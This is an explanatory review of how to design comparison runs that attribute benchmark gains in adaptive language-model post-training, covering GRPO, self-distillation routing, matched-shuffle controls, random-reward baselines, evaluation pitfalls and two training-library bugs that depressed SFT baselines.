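# Controls for attributing gains in the adaptive post-training of language models

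## What adaptive post-training is and what a reported gain can contain

Post-training is the training developers give a language model after its initial training on large text collections. It turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or writes working code. In an ordinary post-training run, the developer fixes the examples, the training objective and the proportions of any mixture in advance. An adaptive scheme changes at least one of these during the run, depending on how the model is doing. Papers that propose such schemes usually report a higher benchmark score than a non-adaptive run achieved. The adaptation may have caused the difference, but the two runs often differ in other ways that could have caused it instead.

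### The training signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers, so it needs a supply of good ones. For each training question, SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check answers. The model samples several answers to each question, known as rollouts, and a program marks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct result or by running tests on the code. Training then makes the successful rollouts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Many developers use SFT first and then RL, a sequence that *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues,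 2025) describes as the standard pipeline.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn the marks into an update. It scores each rollout against the others for the same question, using a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a question, the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator,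 so the advantage comes out as zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, even though the model generated eight rollouts for it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, a group of eight rollouts is unanimous with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% for a question the model solves 50% of the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with public success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the groups would give no signal. Larger groups would reduce this share only so far, because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems in all of its 64 recorded attempts and 4.0%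 in none.

This waste is a major reason designers want to adapt training. A selection made before the run also goes out of date. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system for mathematics, reports that the number of questions with only correct rollouts keeps rising as training proceeds. A question that is too hard early on may become informative later and then too easy.

Self-distillation provides a training signal for questions on which GRPO provides none. It trains the model to match the predictions that the same model makes when given extra information, such as the correct answer. As the student, the model gets only the question and generates a rollout. As the teacher, it gets the question and the extra information, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's rollout, without generating any text of its own. Training then reduces the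 gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

Two versions are common. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), gives the teacher a verified solution. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), gives it either feedback on the attempts, such as error messages, or a successful rollout for the same question. Both give the student guidance at every token instead of one number per rollout. When all eight rollouts fail, OPSD can still provide this guidance, but SDPO can do so only if it has feedback, because there is no successful rollout to show the teacher.

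### What the schemes adapt

Some schemes change which examples the model trains on. Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* discards every question whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and draws more questions until the batch is full. Closed-loop curricula, such as the one tested in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026), shift sampling between difficulty levels as measured accuracy changes.

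Other schemes keep the examples but vary the treatment, or recipe, each one gets, such as GRPO, self-distillation or being skipped. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), by Lv and colleagues, applies RL to a question if the model's average reward on it exceeds a threshold, and SFT otherwise. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the default threshold is zero for Alibaba's Qwen models, so a single correct rollout is enough to trigger RL. Newer routers choose between GRPO and self-distillation. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends correct rollouts to GRPO and failed ones to self-distillation. *From Rollouts to Recipes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead routes whole questions by accuracy and confidence.

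A scheme can also change the mixture of training signals over time without treating individual examples differently. GAC, a controller by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), repeatedly resets the relative weight of the SFT and GRPO losses using estimates of how noisy each signal is and how much the two disagree.

Other schemes change how strongly each example counts. *Harder Is Better* (2026) gives more weight to the questions in a batch on which the model currently earns the lowest average reward. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) instead favours questions that the model solves about half the time.

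These categories overlap. Discarding a question is the same as giving it a weight of zero. HPT assigns a recipe to each question, but as the model improves, more questions pass the threshold and the run shifts from SFT towards RL. A method designed to choose well for each question therefore also produces a schedule, and the schedule alone might explain its success.

### What a gain can contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that the model answers correctly. For most reasoning benchmarks, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the answer key. AIME24, a mathematics competition benchmark that many of these studies use, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. To make the score less variable, researchers sample several answers per problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching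 Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Avg@16, the mean accuracy over 16 sampled answers to each problem.

A gain is the difference between two scores, so what it includes depends on the baseline. A gain over the model as it stood before this round of post-training includes any improvement that reasonable training of any kind would have produced. A gain over a single-recipe run, such as GRPO on every example, excludes the improvement both runs share but still includes the effects of every difference between them.

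Part of a reported gain can come from better answer formatting. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored outputs from released models before and after RL on mathematics. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, a Qwen model's accuracy rose by 30.6 points after RL when the scoring program read only answers inside a typeset box. When the program also read answers stated in the text, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from formatting. This share depends heavily on the starting model. It was close to zero for one larger pair, because the model already boxed its answers when prompted to do so before RL.

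Training can also make larger changes to how a model answers. Some Qwen models have a "thinking mode", in which they write out long reasoning before answering. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B by OPSD with the student's thinking mode off and the teacher's on. With thinking still off at test time, the student's average score on three competitions rose from 19.3 to 33.1 when the teacher received the right solution, to 33.2 when it received the solution to another problem, and to 44.6 when it received none. With the teacher's thinking mode off and the right solution supplied, the score was 19.5. The student had learned to reason at length, and the solutions had made no visible contribution to the gain. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*,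 found that the extra information mattered more. On vision-language problems, solutions from a larger model raised the score by 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the model's own correct solutions, although the larger model's incorrect solutions helped nearly as much as its correct ones.

Some gains over the untrained model require no information about correctness. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. With random rewards, models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to adaptation to the prompt template and recall of test problems, whereas *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that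 random updates can strengthen useful behaviour the model could already produce.

A reported gain can come partly from extra compute, which is easy to overlook because papers often plot scores against training steps. Adding dynamic sampling took the system in *DAPO* from 42 to 50 points on AIME24, the largest increase of any single component. But each step in such a plot is an update, so the plot leaves out the rollouts that dynamic sampling discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the number of sampling steps can be five times the number of learning steps. *DAPO* argues that the longest rollouts dominate generation time anyway, and reports that its run reached the same score faster with dynamic sampling than without. Whether dynamic sampling used extra compute therefore depends partly on whether compute is measured in rollouts or hours. Measuring the model's progress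 also takes time. In one representative set of runs by Pant and colleagues, the closed-loop curriculum took 12.9 hours and plain GRPO took 10.8. Compute can also increase at test time. The best models that He and colleagues trained wrote answers about four to six times as long as before.

The two runs may have used different data. A scheme that selects examples trains on a different set from its baseline, and that set might have been better for any model, whatever its progress. Self-distillation can draw on reference solutions, while GRPO uses only the final answers. The training data can also overlap with the test data. The original SDPO experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, used the same problems for training and testing and held back only some of the checks on each program. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested on separate problems, 200 steps of GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's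 score by 3.7 points, while 200 steps of SDPO lowered it by 2.5.

Three further explanations concern the recipes, and they are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a run with HPT outscores a run with GRPO alone. The HPT run included SFT on written solutions, which the other run lacked, so using several recipes may have been enough to produce the gain. The HPT run also probably used more SFT early and more RL later, so the gain may have come from a good schedule that would have worked for any set of questions. Or the gain may have come from a good assignment of examples to recipes, with SFT going to the particular questions the model was failing. Only this last explanation depends on the router's choices about individual examples.

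Adaptive post-training does not guarantee a gain. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), a rule that phased out SFT as the average reward rose scored about a point higher than pure GRPO on all three reported tool-use measures. With a higher reward threshold, the same rule scored lower than pure GRPO on all three.

The remaining possible source of a reported gain is chance. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the sampling of rollouts. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. Pant and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with plain GRPO and four seeds, and got accuracies of 43.2, 47.0, 7.7 and 7.7%. Their adaptive curriculum scored higher on every seed, but its lead was 2.6 points on one and 32.2 on another.

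## Turning the claim into a set of comparison runs

A claim such as "adaptive routing improves reasoning" is too vague to test because it leaves out what the routing is compared with. A testable version specifies two training conditions, or arms, and the one difference between them. For a router, the claim might be that Qwen3-4B scores higher on AIME24 when the router picks each question's recipe than when the recipe is picked at random, with the same number of questions per recipe and the same number of rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) applies the same rule to ablations, experiments that remove one component of a method, by keeping the budget, seeds and metrics fixed.

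Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, followed this rule when testing a method that trains a small model with token-by-token guidance from a larger teacher. To save teacher tokens, the method sends the teacher only some of the small model's rollouts. It keeps only questions with both right and wrong rollouts, then picks one wrong rollout per question by comparing the model's internal states with those behind a right one. To test the restriction on questions, the team picked wrong rollouts at random in both arms and changed only which questions were eligible. The restriction added 0.41, 0.47 and 0.34 points on three pairs of models, and all three 95% intervals were above zero. To test the choice of rollout, they kept the restriction in both arms and changed only the selection rule. Their selection rule beat random choice by 0.62, 0.74 and 0.59 points,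 with two of the three intervals above zero. When they compared it with a simpler version of the same rule, all three intervals for the difference included zero. Every arm used about 5% of the teacher tokens of an ordinary run, but the arms could still differ in how many questions they covered and how many updates they made.

### Four claims that papers run together

Papers on adaptive post-training often make four claims at once. The pipeline claim is that the whole method scores higher than another method. The mixing claim is that training with several recipes beats training with the best of them alone. The schedule claim is that changing the proportions of the recipes during the run helps. The assignment claim is that choosing each example's recipe based on the model's current state helps, for instance based on whether the model has just answered correctly.

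Evidence for a pipeline claim may not settle the other three. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in a single stage with fixed settings. It averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. A rival model, ProRL-V2, averaged 53.1% after nine stages with changing settings and about twice the compute. The nine stages were evidently not necessary for a score of that size. The comparison doesn't show whether they helped ProRL-V2, because the two pipelines also differ in rollouts per question, sampling and length limits.

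The schedule and assignment claims are especially easy to confuse because, as with HPT, choosing a recipe for each example also produces a schedule. The router in Li and colleagues' *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* sends about 40% of rollouts to self-distillation at first, and a smaller share as the model gets more answers right. *scOPD* (2026), on language models that annotate single-cell data, compares a similar router with three runs that apply both training signals together. One uses a fixed weight for self-distillation, one varies the weight with the source of the teacher's extra information, and one gives the teacher the correct answer for every rollout. The paper presents the results as support for routing each rollout to the signal that suits it. But the router also moves from self-distillation towards GRPO over training, and none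 of the three alternatives assigns rollouts at random in the same changing proportions. The schedule could therefore explain some or all of the router's advantage.

Showing that a controller responds to the model's state is also not enough, because it may still do no better than a fixed schedule. Chadha (2026), in *A Score Is Not a Policy*, studied a small reasoning model that makes eight passes over a problem, with a controller that decides when to replace the current plan. In one of three training runs, the controller varied its timing widely from problem to problem. But in all three, the best fixed timing for the same trained model scored higher, by 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 points. Chadha picked the best fixed timing by its test score, which slightly inflates its score, so the smallest gap means almost nothing. For the first run's model, Chadha also computed the score of an ideal controller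 that knows the outcome of every timing in advance. The best fixed timing achieved about 71% of the ideal controller's gain over random timing, which left little for any controller to add.

### The sequence of arms

Eight arms, each differing from the one before in one respect, pull the four claims apart. The scores in this table are invented.

| Arm | What changes from the arm above | What the step measures | Invented score | Step |
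|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 40.0 | – |
| Best single recipe | Training begins, with one recipe for every example | Improvement from ordinary training, including better answer formatting | 50.0 | +10.0 |
| Same recipe at matched compute | The budget rises to that of the full method | Extra compute | 53.0 | +3.0 |
| Best fixed mixture | Several recipes in constant proportions | The presence of several recipes and any data they bring | 56.0 | +3.0 |
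| Replayed schedule | The proportions follow a record from another adaptive run | Change over time | 57.0 | +1.0 |
| Matched shuffle | The proportions come from the router's decisions in this run | A schedule that reacts to this run | 57.2 | +0.2 |
| Simple rule | A one-line rule decides which examples get which recipe | Assignment on an obvious signal | 58.0 | +0.8 |
| Full method | The complete router decides | Assignment on the remaining signals | 58.5 | +0.5 |

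Each step from one arm to the next isolates a single effect only if the other conditions stay constant. From the matched-compute arm onwards, every arm has the same budget, measured in a unit that the experimenter fixes beforehand. The fixed mixture, the replayed schedule and the matched shuffle all assign examples to recipes at random. If the replayed arm used the router's assignments and the shuffle did not, their difference would combine two effects. The simple rule should also assign as many examples to each recipe as the router would, or it will change the schedule along with the assignment.

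In the matched shuffle, the router makes its decisions from the current model as usual, and the training code then permutes them among the examples. If the router assigns 30 questions to self-distillation and 70 to GRPO, the arm keeps those counts but chooses the questions for each at random. The full method's lead over this arm, 1.3 points in the example, is the value of choosing which questions get which method. The shuffle's lead over the replayed schedule is the value of adapting the schedule to this particular run. That value will probably be small when runs with different seeds improve at about the same pace, since their schedules will be similar. The replayed schedule's lead over the fixed mixture is the value of changing the mixture over time.

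Suppose a paper with these scores compared its method only with the best single recipe at its usual budget. It would report a gain of 8.5 points and, most likely, credit the router. The gain breaks down as follows:

8.5 = 3.0 (compute) + 3.0 (mixing) + 1.0 (change over time) + 0.2 (reaction to this run) + 1.3 (assignment)

Compute and mixing account for 6.0 points, or 71% of the gain. Choosing the right recipe for each example accounts for 15%, and a one-line rule achieves more than half of that. A developer with these results might reasonably use the fixed mixture without the router. The small gains are also the hardest to establish, because each is a difference between two noisy scores.

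*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports part of such a sequence, though for schedules of training settings, such as the learning rate, rather than for recipes. Its system uses language-model agents that inspect each stage of a GRPO run and choose the settings for the next. The starting model averaged 34.0% on three tasks. The best of eight randomly chosen fixed settings raised the average to 44.3%, a four-stage schedule that the system had found on a different task raised it to 45.3%, and a new adaptive search on each task raised it to 47.2%. Fixed settings therefore accounted for about 10 of the 13 points gained. The adaptive search's 1.9-point lead over the borrowed schedule depends on one task: it led by 6.4 points on questions about scientific papers and by 0.2 on general science, but trailed by 0.8 on chemistry. Because the borrowed schedule came from another task, this comparison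 also combines the benefit of suiting the settings to the task with the benefit of reacting to the run. Replaying each task's own schedule in a fresh run would separate the two.

### Why the shuffle keeps the router's proportions

Statisticians have a close counterpart to the matched shuffle, for rules that decide which people should receive a treatment. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, compare such a rule with random treatment of the same proportion of people. Let *f* be the rule, *X* what it knows about a person, *p* the share of people it treats, and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) a person's outcome with and without treatment. With E standing for the average over the population, the value of choosing individually is

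E[*Y*(*f*(*X*))] − *p* · E[*Y*(1)] − (1 − *p*) · E[*Y*(0)]

Their illustration compares a rule that treats 80% of people with one that treats 20%. The first has the better average outcome because the treatment helps on average. But it does worse than treating a random 80%, while the second does better than treating a random 20%. Similarly, a router can look good just because it sends most questions to the stronger recipe. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts this comparison against random treatment with a comparison against treating everyone, which in post-training corresponds to the single-recipe arm.

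Imai and Li assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, so their random benchmark is a weighted average of two outcomes that a single randomised trial can estimate. This assumption fails in post-training because all the training examples update the same model. A run with half its questions on GRPO and half on SFT may score above or below both single-recipe runs. An experimenter therefore cannot calculate the shuffle's score from those two runs and has to budget for training it separately.

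Reversing the router does not replace the shuffle either. *H²SD* (2026) reports that swapping its treatments for successful and failed rollouts pushed scores below those of the untrained model in every setting. This shows that a bad assignment can do harm, but not how much better the chosen assignment is than a random one. The swap also changes the share of rollouts that get each treatment. If 30% of rollouts succeed, the treatment meant for successes goes from 30% of the rollouts to 70%.

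### When the parts interact

The breakdown above adds up whatever the scores are, because every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The share that each part receives can still depend on the order in which the experimenter adds the parts. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, provide a real example with two older RL algorithms, TRPO and PPO. PPO has a different update step, and its standard code also contains adjustments, such as reward scaling, that the TRPO code lacked. The team trained all four combinations. These are the mean rewards on Humanoid, a simulated walking task:

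| | Without the adjustments | With the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO step | 586 | 1030 |
| PPO step | 674 | 806 |

Going from plain TRPO to full PPO gains 220. If the PPO step is added first, it accounts for 88 of this and the adjustments for 132. If the adjustments are added first, they account for 444 and the PPO step for −224. The two effects are not additive, because the adjustments help far more with the TRPO step than with the PPO step. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since each figure averages at least 80 trained agents, although the team tuned the adjustments separately for TRPO.

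The same numbers show why removing a component is a different test from adding it. Adding the PPO step to plain TRPO raises the reward by 88, but removing the step from full PPO, with the adjustments left in, also raises it, by 224. Whether the step appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which test an experimenter runs.

There is a similar case in language-model training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised a baseline's projected final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the same fix from the finished recipe made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's explanation is that the fix mainly stabilises GRPO-type losses, and the finished recipe uses a different loss. A removal test alone would have made the fix look almost worthless. Testing a component only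 by adding it can also mislead. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) tested the components of a game-playing agent in both directions. One component, which learns a distribution of future rewards instead of an average, sometimes lowered scores when it was the only one added to the basic agent.

For routers, mixing and assignment are the most likely to interact. Suppose self-distillation helps on questions the model fails and hurts on the rest. A fixed mixture that assigns questions at random might then score 2 points below GRPO alone, while the router scores 4 points above it. If the schedule made no difference, the mixing step would change the score by −2 points and the assignment step by +6. The conclusion that mixing does not help would then hold only for random assignment.

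One remedy is to average each part's contribution over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for explaining why two financial forecasts differ. In the Humanoid example, it assigns −68 to the PPO step and 288 to the adjustments. These figures no longer depend on order, but they don't show the interaction, which is the more useful finding. The method also requires testing every combination of parts, so *k* parts need 2*ᵏ* arms. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent and found that adding the component that looks best at each stage is an unreliable way to choose a set. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a planned half of the 16 combinations of four components, which still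 separates each component's own effect from the interactions between pairs. Those two studies did not have to train a language model for each combination.

Most combinations do not exist for a router, because a schedule or an assignment requires a mixture. The four that remain combine fixed or changing proportions with assignment by chance or by the model's state. Li and colleagues, in *From Rollouts to Recipes*, tested both combinations with fixed proportions. One arm assigned questions to four treatments by chance in the ratio 3:3:3:1. The other ranked the questions by current accuracy and filled the same quotas in that order, and it did much better. This is good evidence that assignment by the model's state helps when the proportions are fixed. Their full router did slightly better still on most benchmarks, but it could also change the proportions, so this further gain cannot be attributed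 to its richer signals alone.

### Which arms a small budget should keep

Every study can include the starting model, which needs testing but no further training. The other arms to keep depend on the claim.

| Claim | Minimum trained arms | Next arm to add |
|---|---|---|
| This pipeline scores higher | Full method; standard recipe at matched compute | Best single recipe at matched compute, if the standard recipe is a different one |
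| Mixing recipes helps | Best fixed mixture; best single recipe at matched compute | A second fixed mixture, in case the first was a poor choice |
| Changing the mixture over time helps | Replayed schedule; best fixed mixture | Matched shuffle, if the claim is that the schedule must react to the run |
| Assigning recipes by the model's state helps | Full method; matched shuffle | Simple rule, if the claim is that the router needs all its signals |

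The mixing and schedule claims can be tested without including the full method in the comparison, although someone must have run it once to record a schedule for replay. A paper that makes all four claims on a tight budget can manage with four trained arms: the best single recipe at matched compute, the best fixed mixture, the matched shuffle and the full method. Without the replayed schedule, the shuffle's lead over the fixed mixture measures the value of a changing schedule but doesn't show whether the schedule had to react to the run.

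The single-recipe arm is worth keeping even when the paper makes only the assignment claim. A router can beat a shuffled version of its own assignments and still do worse than GRPO applied to every example, if the other recipes hurt performance enough. The assignment claim would then be true, but GRPO alone would be the better choice.

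## Checking the starting model and the standard recipe

If the starting model or the standard recipe scores lower than it should, at least part of the gain that the later controls are meant to explain doesn't exist. In the invented example above, the single recipe at matched compute scored 53.0 and the full method 58.5. Suppose a software fault had lowered the single recipe's score by 5 points, and its real score is 58.0. The full method's lead then shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.5, and the effect of mixing changes from +3.0 to −2.0. The router's 1.3-point lead over the matched shuffle would remain, but it would only recover most of the 2.0 points lost by mixing.

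A fault that all the arms share can be just as misleading. If SFT is broken in every arm, a router can gain simply by avoiding it. The router will then beat the shuffle because of a skill that isn't needed once SFT works.

### The starting model's score

In an online critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. In most of them, the reported score for the model before RL was well below the developer's official figure or the result of a standardised evaluation. In several, even the score after RL was below that official or standardised score. The likely causes they list are the answer format, the program that extracts the answer, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are), the limit on answer length, and a lack of worked examples in the prompt. A researcher can fix all of these without training the model.

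The comparison sets a trained model's score from one evaluation against an untrained model's score from another, and the better evaluation might have raised both scores. Finding out requires testing both models in the same way, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score. Their critique is good evidence that the papers had not established their gains, but it doesn't show that the gains were zero.

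One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), has the data to show how much an evaluation setting can matter. It reports tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, on MATH-500 with several prompts. The last two rows of this table give the model's scores after RL, for comparison.

| Condition | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, developer's default prompt | 49.4 |
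| Untrained, short prompt announcing a maths problem | 55.8 |
| Untrained, prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6 |
| Untrained, prompt from an RL study | 63.2 |
| Untrained, with a fixed opening sentence about using Python | 64.4 |
| Untrained, meaningless Latin placeholder text before the question | 68.8 |
| After RL with random rewards, default prompt | 70.8 |
| After RL with true rewards, default prompt | 78.5 |

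The placeholder text alone raised the score by 19.4 points. The scoring program could extract an answer from 84% of the responses with the placeholder text and 93% with the evaluation study's prompt, so easier extraction does not explain the increase. Shao and colleagues warn that other irrelevant prompts do not always help. When they trained the model with several of the prompts, the runs with the default prompt, the short prompt and the RL study's prompt converged to similar scores. A poor prompt therefore inflated the gain by lowering the starting score, with little effect on the final score.

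The scoring program also needs checking. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

An experimenter can first try to reproduce the developer's official score, using the same problems, number of worked examples, temperature and length limit. If the result falls short, reading a sample of the answers that the checker rejected will often reveal why. For example, answers may stop at the length limit, or correct answers may be in an unexpected format. The experimenter can then try a handful of reasonable prompts on problems outside the test set. Every arm, including the starting model, should have the same list of prompts to choose from. If only the new method gets a well-chosen prompt, the comparison will measure the effect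 of the prompt as well as that of the method.

### Random rewards as a control

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment on whether the reward is responsible for the gain. Shao and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on the same problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. In one arm a program checked the answers as usual, and in the other rewards were assigned by coin flip. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so any gain in that arm must have had another source.

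The first release of the paper reported gains of 15.8 points with random rewards and 24.6 with true rewards, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's post in the Interconnects newsletter. Later versions give 21.4 and 29.1. Either way, the gain from random rewards is about 8 or 9 points smaller than the gain from true rewards, or roughly two thirds to three quarters as large. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in a typeset box raised it by 13.8.

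Part of the explanation is a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards made this useful habit more common, eventually raising the share of answers with code to about 95%. The fixed opening sentence about Python had a similar effect without training. The habit did not help everywhere. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models were released, rewards without correct information changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better.

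It is still unclear how random rewards can strengthen one habit over another. The average advantage of any rollout is zero when rewards are random, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction since the model generated the batch. If the limit is 20%, a token that began at 2% stops gaining at 2.4%, while a token that began at 85% can never reach its limit of 102%. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to do. When the team switched clipping off, the average gain disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

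Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found supporting evidence by changing the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two methods designed to follow the true gradient of the expected reward, RLOO and REBEL, and with two that use clipping, PPO and GRPO. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another, so a single random-reward run is a poor control. The team also tested a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, here with equal average rewards. The learner developed no preference under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, but under GRPO it drifted towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start, so the bias doesn't require a language model.

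Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that clipping explains the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they calculated bounds on the bias from clipping and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, which does not by itself raise accuracy. They also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that an accurate model produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so this training harms it less than it harms a weaker model.

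*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether rollout quality alone explains the effect. It used two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more task-focused data. Both learned from identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. On the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. On the later checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both learned from the same rollouts, something about the learner must matter too. Results varied widely between runs. In the set where the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, one run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%.

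Memorised test problems may explain some of the Qwen results, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* argued. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that as a contaminated Qwen model trained on spurious rewards, it assigned more probability to the answers and less to the questions, which the paper attributes to recall of stored answers. But the OLMo gains occurred on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

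Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method*, studied when this and other surprising results hold, such as the claim that one training example can match a full dataset. They measured each model's existing ability on the task by its pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Many of the surprising results appeared only when pass@k was already high. On tasks that were hard for the model, it learned little from the techniques behind these results, while ordinary RL remained effective.

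The current evidence therefore suggests only that random rewards can raise a benchmark score when the starting model already has most of the required ability, and that true rewards matter more when it does not. The mechanism remains in dispute. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues still attributes the effect to clipping, despite the objections. For experiment design, the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and including spurious-reward baselines as "diagnostic controls".

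In adaptive training, many routers use the checker's verdict to choose a recipe, so a control that replaces the verdict with a coin flip randomises the choice of recipe as well as the reward. To change only the reward, the experimenter should give the router the true verdict and the GRPO update a random one. If the adaptive scheme still beats its baseline when both have random rewards, its lead doesn't depend on informative GRPO rewards. The lead could still come from written solutions, or from the router's access to the true verdicts.

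### Two bugs in the standard recipe

A team that proposes an alternative to SFT followed by RL also has to train this standard recipe as a baseline, and may check it less carefully than its own method. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, audited the baseline in papers reporting that mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and RL in one stage, beat the standard recipe. They found two bugs in the software that several of the teams had used for their SFT baselines.

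The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of examples often does not fit into a graphics processor's memory, so DeepSpeed splits it into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient for each (the change to every parameter that would reduce the loss), adds the gradients up and then updates the model once. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, in the computer's main memory. With this option on, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer, but training did not crash and the loss still fell. If a batch of 64 examples was split into four micro-batches of 16, the model processed all 64 but learned from only 16.

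DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the bug in September 2024 while repairing the code that adds up gradients. A commenter had pointed out the new fault, according to the note on the eventual correction, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrected a related fault, in which a different combination of settings silently discarded every gradient except the last.

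The other bug miscalculated the average loss. SFT should average the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF, a training library that several of the baselines used, averaged it within each mini-batch and then took the mean of those averages. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the mean of the two averages is 1.5, because each token in the smaller mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one.

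The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the SFT baselines' results, because the teams had written their mixed-policy methods in verl, a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The averaging bug was also present in verl until November 2025, so it could have affected the mixed-policy methods too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in the two mixed-policy methods they trained themselves.

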